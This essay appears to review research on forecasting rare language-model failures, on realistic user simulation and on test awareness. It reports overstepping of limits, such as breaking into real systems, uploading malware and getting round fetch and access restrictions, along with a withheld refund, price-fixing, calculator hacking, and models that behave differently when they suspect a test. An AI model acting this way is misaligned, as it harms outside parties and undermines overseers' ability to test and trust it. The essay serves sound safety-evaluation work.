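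A model's replies to the same query vary, so even a query it normally refuses has some small probability of producing a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for a modest number of queries and extrapolate from the highest values to the much larger number of queries expected in deployment.

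Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, or 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001, or 10⁻³. Ten times as many queries reduced the size of the exponent from 4 to 3, which is a factor of ¾. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase reduces it by the same factor:

| Number of queries | Size of the exponent | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
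|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 0.054 |

In this example, a test of 1,000 queries would probably show no harmful replies, but the worst query out of a million would produce one about 5% of the time.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line far enough into the tail.

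The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For misaligned choices, such as seeking power, the forecast's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. These choices were answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that they might not match what the model would do when responding freely.

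### Two later tests of the extrapolation

Measuring a tiny probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation by altering a model's internal activity so that it produced harmful replies more often. They then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so a reply that the altered model is 100 times as likely to write counts as one hundredth. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

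They used these estimates for 30% of their queries to accurately forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first. The 7,725 queries were also paraphrases of 309 questions, so a random split would usually put versions of the same question in both groups.

The chance of a harmful reply can also depend heavily on wording. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful reply, but with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the chance was 28%. A test that includes each question in only one form could miss such a case.

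Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the extrapolation consistently fails. They used real WildChat messages marked as toxic to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, and by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error.

The likely cause is a rare kind of message that the test set lacks. Suppose one message in 1,000 is much more likely than the rest to trigger the behavior. A test of 250 messages has a 78% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 2,050 messages has an 87% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, its near misses all come from ordinary messages, and extrapolating from them gives a wrong prediction for deployment.

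Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, and in their two main experiments this reduced the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60. But for a model that already exists, a low forecast is reassuring only if the test covers the kinds of situation that matter. Jones and colleagues assumed this coverage by drawing their test and deployment queries from the same source. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000.

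The extrapolation is also harder for open-ended conversations because it requires a number for how close each run came to a failure, and most studies of self-play record only where the run ended up. Angell and colleagues write that applying their method to longer conversations would require a model of how the user responds.

### Simulated users are too cooperative

Researchers often use a language model to simulate the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks, such as changing a flight, using the same customer service agent throughout. The simulators gave all their information early and were rarely ambiguous or frustrated. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach without comment, whereas people would object. The agent succeeded more often with the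 simulators than with people.

The researchers combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The average hides large differences between the parts:

| | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| How it shares information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
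| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Gap in the agent's success rate (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.096 |

As a simulated user, GPT-4o wrote very little like a person, but the agent's success rate with it was almost as close to the rate with human users as the rates for two groups of people were to each other. A simulator may be adequate for estimating how often an agent completes a task. It is less suitable for studying flattery, emotional reliance or escalating arguments, because there the researcher also wants to know how the user reacts. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, so newer models may not fix this.

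*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an LLM judge rated simulated users higher than a reference set of human dialogues, 0.851 to 0.772. Longer and more cooperative conversations explain part of the difference, and the scores for clarity and awareness of context were nearly equal. A high rating from a judge is therefore no evidence that a simulated user is realistic.

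The gap between tests and deployment is even wider in self-play, because no one plays the user. A real person who received a string of spiral emoji would probably change the subject or close the window, but the other copy of the model has to reply.

### Deployed agents have tools and goals

Many agents now edit files, send messages and use websites, and one job can involve hundreds of such actions. Testers often cannot replicate every outside system the agent uses, but if an unreleased model acts on the real systems, it may cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

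One solution is to have a second model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that point in the session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

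Realistic responses can make a test more convincing, but they don't show why an agent did something. An Andon Labs slide published by AI Engineer (2026) quotes Claude Opus 4.6 during Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business. The agent had promised a customer a $3.50 refund but hadn't sent it, and it considered keeping the money because "every dollar counts". Other agents gave the excuse that the customer was only simulated.

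These reasons lead to different forecasts. An agent that keeps the money to raise its balance might well keep a real customer's money too, especially if its owner judges it on profit. An agent that keeps it because no customer exists might refund a real one. An agent's stated reason may not be the real one, so a better test would vary how real the customer seems and check whether the refund rate changes.

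### Does the model notice that it is a test?

If models behave differently when they recognize a test, the results will be misleading even if the test's users and tools are realistic. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own behavior and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

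Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In 1.2 to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use. In the replayed conversations, every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its real-use level. This similarity to real use is probably replay's clearest advantage over tests written by hand.

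Self-play is likely to do badly by the same standard. Few users open a conversation by granting a model complete freedom, and the Claude Opus 4.5 copies in the February experiment seemed to detect at once that they were two AIs. Researchers could test whether a model can tell self-play transcripts from real conversations. A high success rate would be a reason not to assume that self-play behavior carries over to real use, though it wouldn't prove that the setting changed the behavior.

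A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it uploaded malware to PyPI, a public repository of Python software.

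Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased toward believing that the environment wasn't real. Making it somewhat clearer that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model that writes "this is only a test" may therefore do the same thing in a real situation, so a developer can't safely dismiss bad conduct in a simulation because the model had noticed it was being tested.

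### Did anything anticipate the incidents of 2026?

The incidents are a useful check because real systems were involved and nobody had designed the outcome. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of unintended action:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
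- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behavior was much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents.

Two copies of a model that only talk to each other can't do any of these things, because they have no tools and no restrictions to work around. The topics they choose give no obvious clue to whether the model would do them in deployment. Open-ended studies with tools come closer to testing this. In AI Village, for example, Claude agents sent emails with made-up claims, which resembles the case where Claude submitted a form it should not have. But the organizers didn't use this to predict how later models would behave.

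Anthropic states that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also disclosed models reaching real systems during safety testing. Sheahan (2026) of OpenAI had written in January, in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

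Anthropic had nevertheless seen milder forms of the same problems. In a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then found reasons to take part in it. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details through low-level access to running programs. Anthropic calls the first biased reasoning and the second recklessness, and it found both in the later incidents.

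This is the best evidence that observing an agent's behavior, as well as its scores, can reveal a tendency that matters later. But it falls well short of a forecast, because Anthropic published the connection after the incidents. Long tests also turn up many kinds of bad conduct, most of which may never lead to an incident, so judging the warning would require knowing how many similar warnings were not followed by one. All these incidents happened in evaluations or internal use, so they only partly show what customers will experience.

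### Rare behavior or a rare situation?

After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that stood out. It found no other cases of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million transcripts, so the behavior appears to be very rare.

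The situation, an impossible exercise with an accidental connection to the internet, was rare. But when Anthropic recreated it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

The overall rate of a failure is how often the situation comes up multiplied by how often the model misbehaves in it. If a situation comes up once in ten million conversations and a model misbehaves in it 80% of the time, the overall rate is one in 12.5 million. A random sample of a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing the situation, while ten runs of a test that recreates it would produce about eight failures. Sampling ordinary use is the right way to estimate common behavior, but testing for a failure this rare requires someone to think of the situation first.

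In the recreated tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the 30% figure applies to real systems.

### A source of hypotheses

An open-ended measure can reveal unexpected behavior even if it predicts nothing, and a targeted test can then measure how often that behavior happens and under what conditions. Anthropic defends case studies of misbehaving agents on its Alignment Science Blog, arguing that once researchers have an example of an agent altering records or hiding a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. Anthropic added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release testing only after the incidents had shown that it was needed.

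A method can find a problem and still measure its rate poorly. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in real use with GPT-5.1, is an example. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search over replayed conversations with that model and found the behavior, so OpenAI could have used the search to find it before the release. But the same method later underestimated the behavior's rate in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21.

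Even with this defense, open-ended measures need testing, since a method of discovery can also fail. Williams and colleagues predicted in advance that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, or 20 in 700,000. A sample of 700,000 replies has a 99.5% chance of containing at least ten cases of a behavior that common, and the researchers assumed that their search would detect any behavior with at least ten cases. The search found no new kind of misalignment. The conclusion depends on that assumption, and their only evidence for the search's sensitivity is that it found calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

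A developer could test self-play in a similar way by recording, before each release, how often copies of the new model end up discussing consciousness. After the release, it could use a system such as Clio to measure how often the topic comes up with users, applying the same definition each time. If self-play has predictive value, the models should rank in the same order on both measures, and self-play should predict changes in how often the topic comes up with users better than assuming that each model will behave like the last. The rankings would match by chance one time in six with three models, but only one time in 120 with five.
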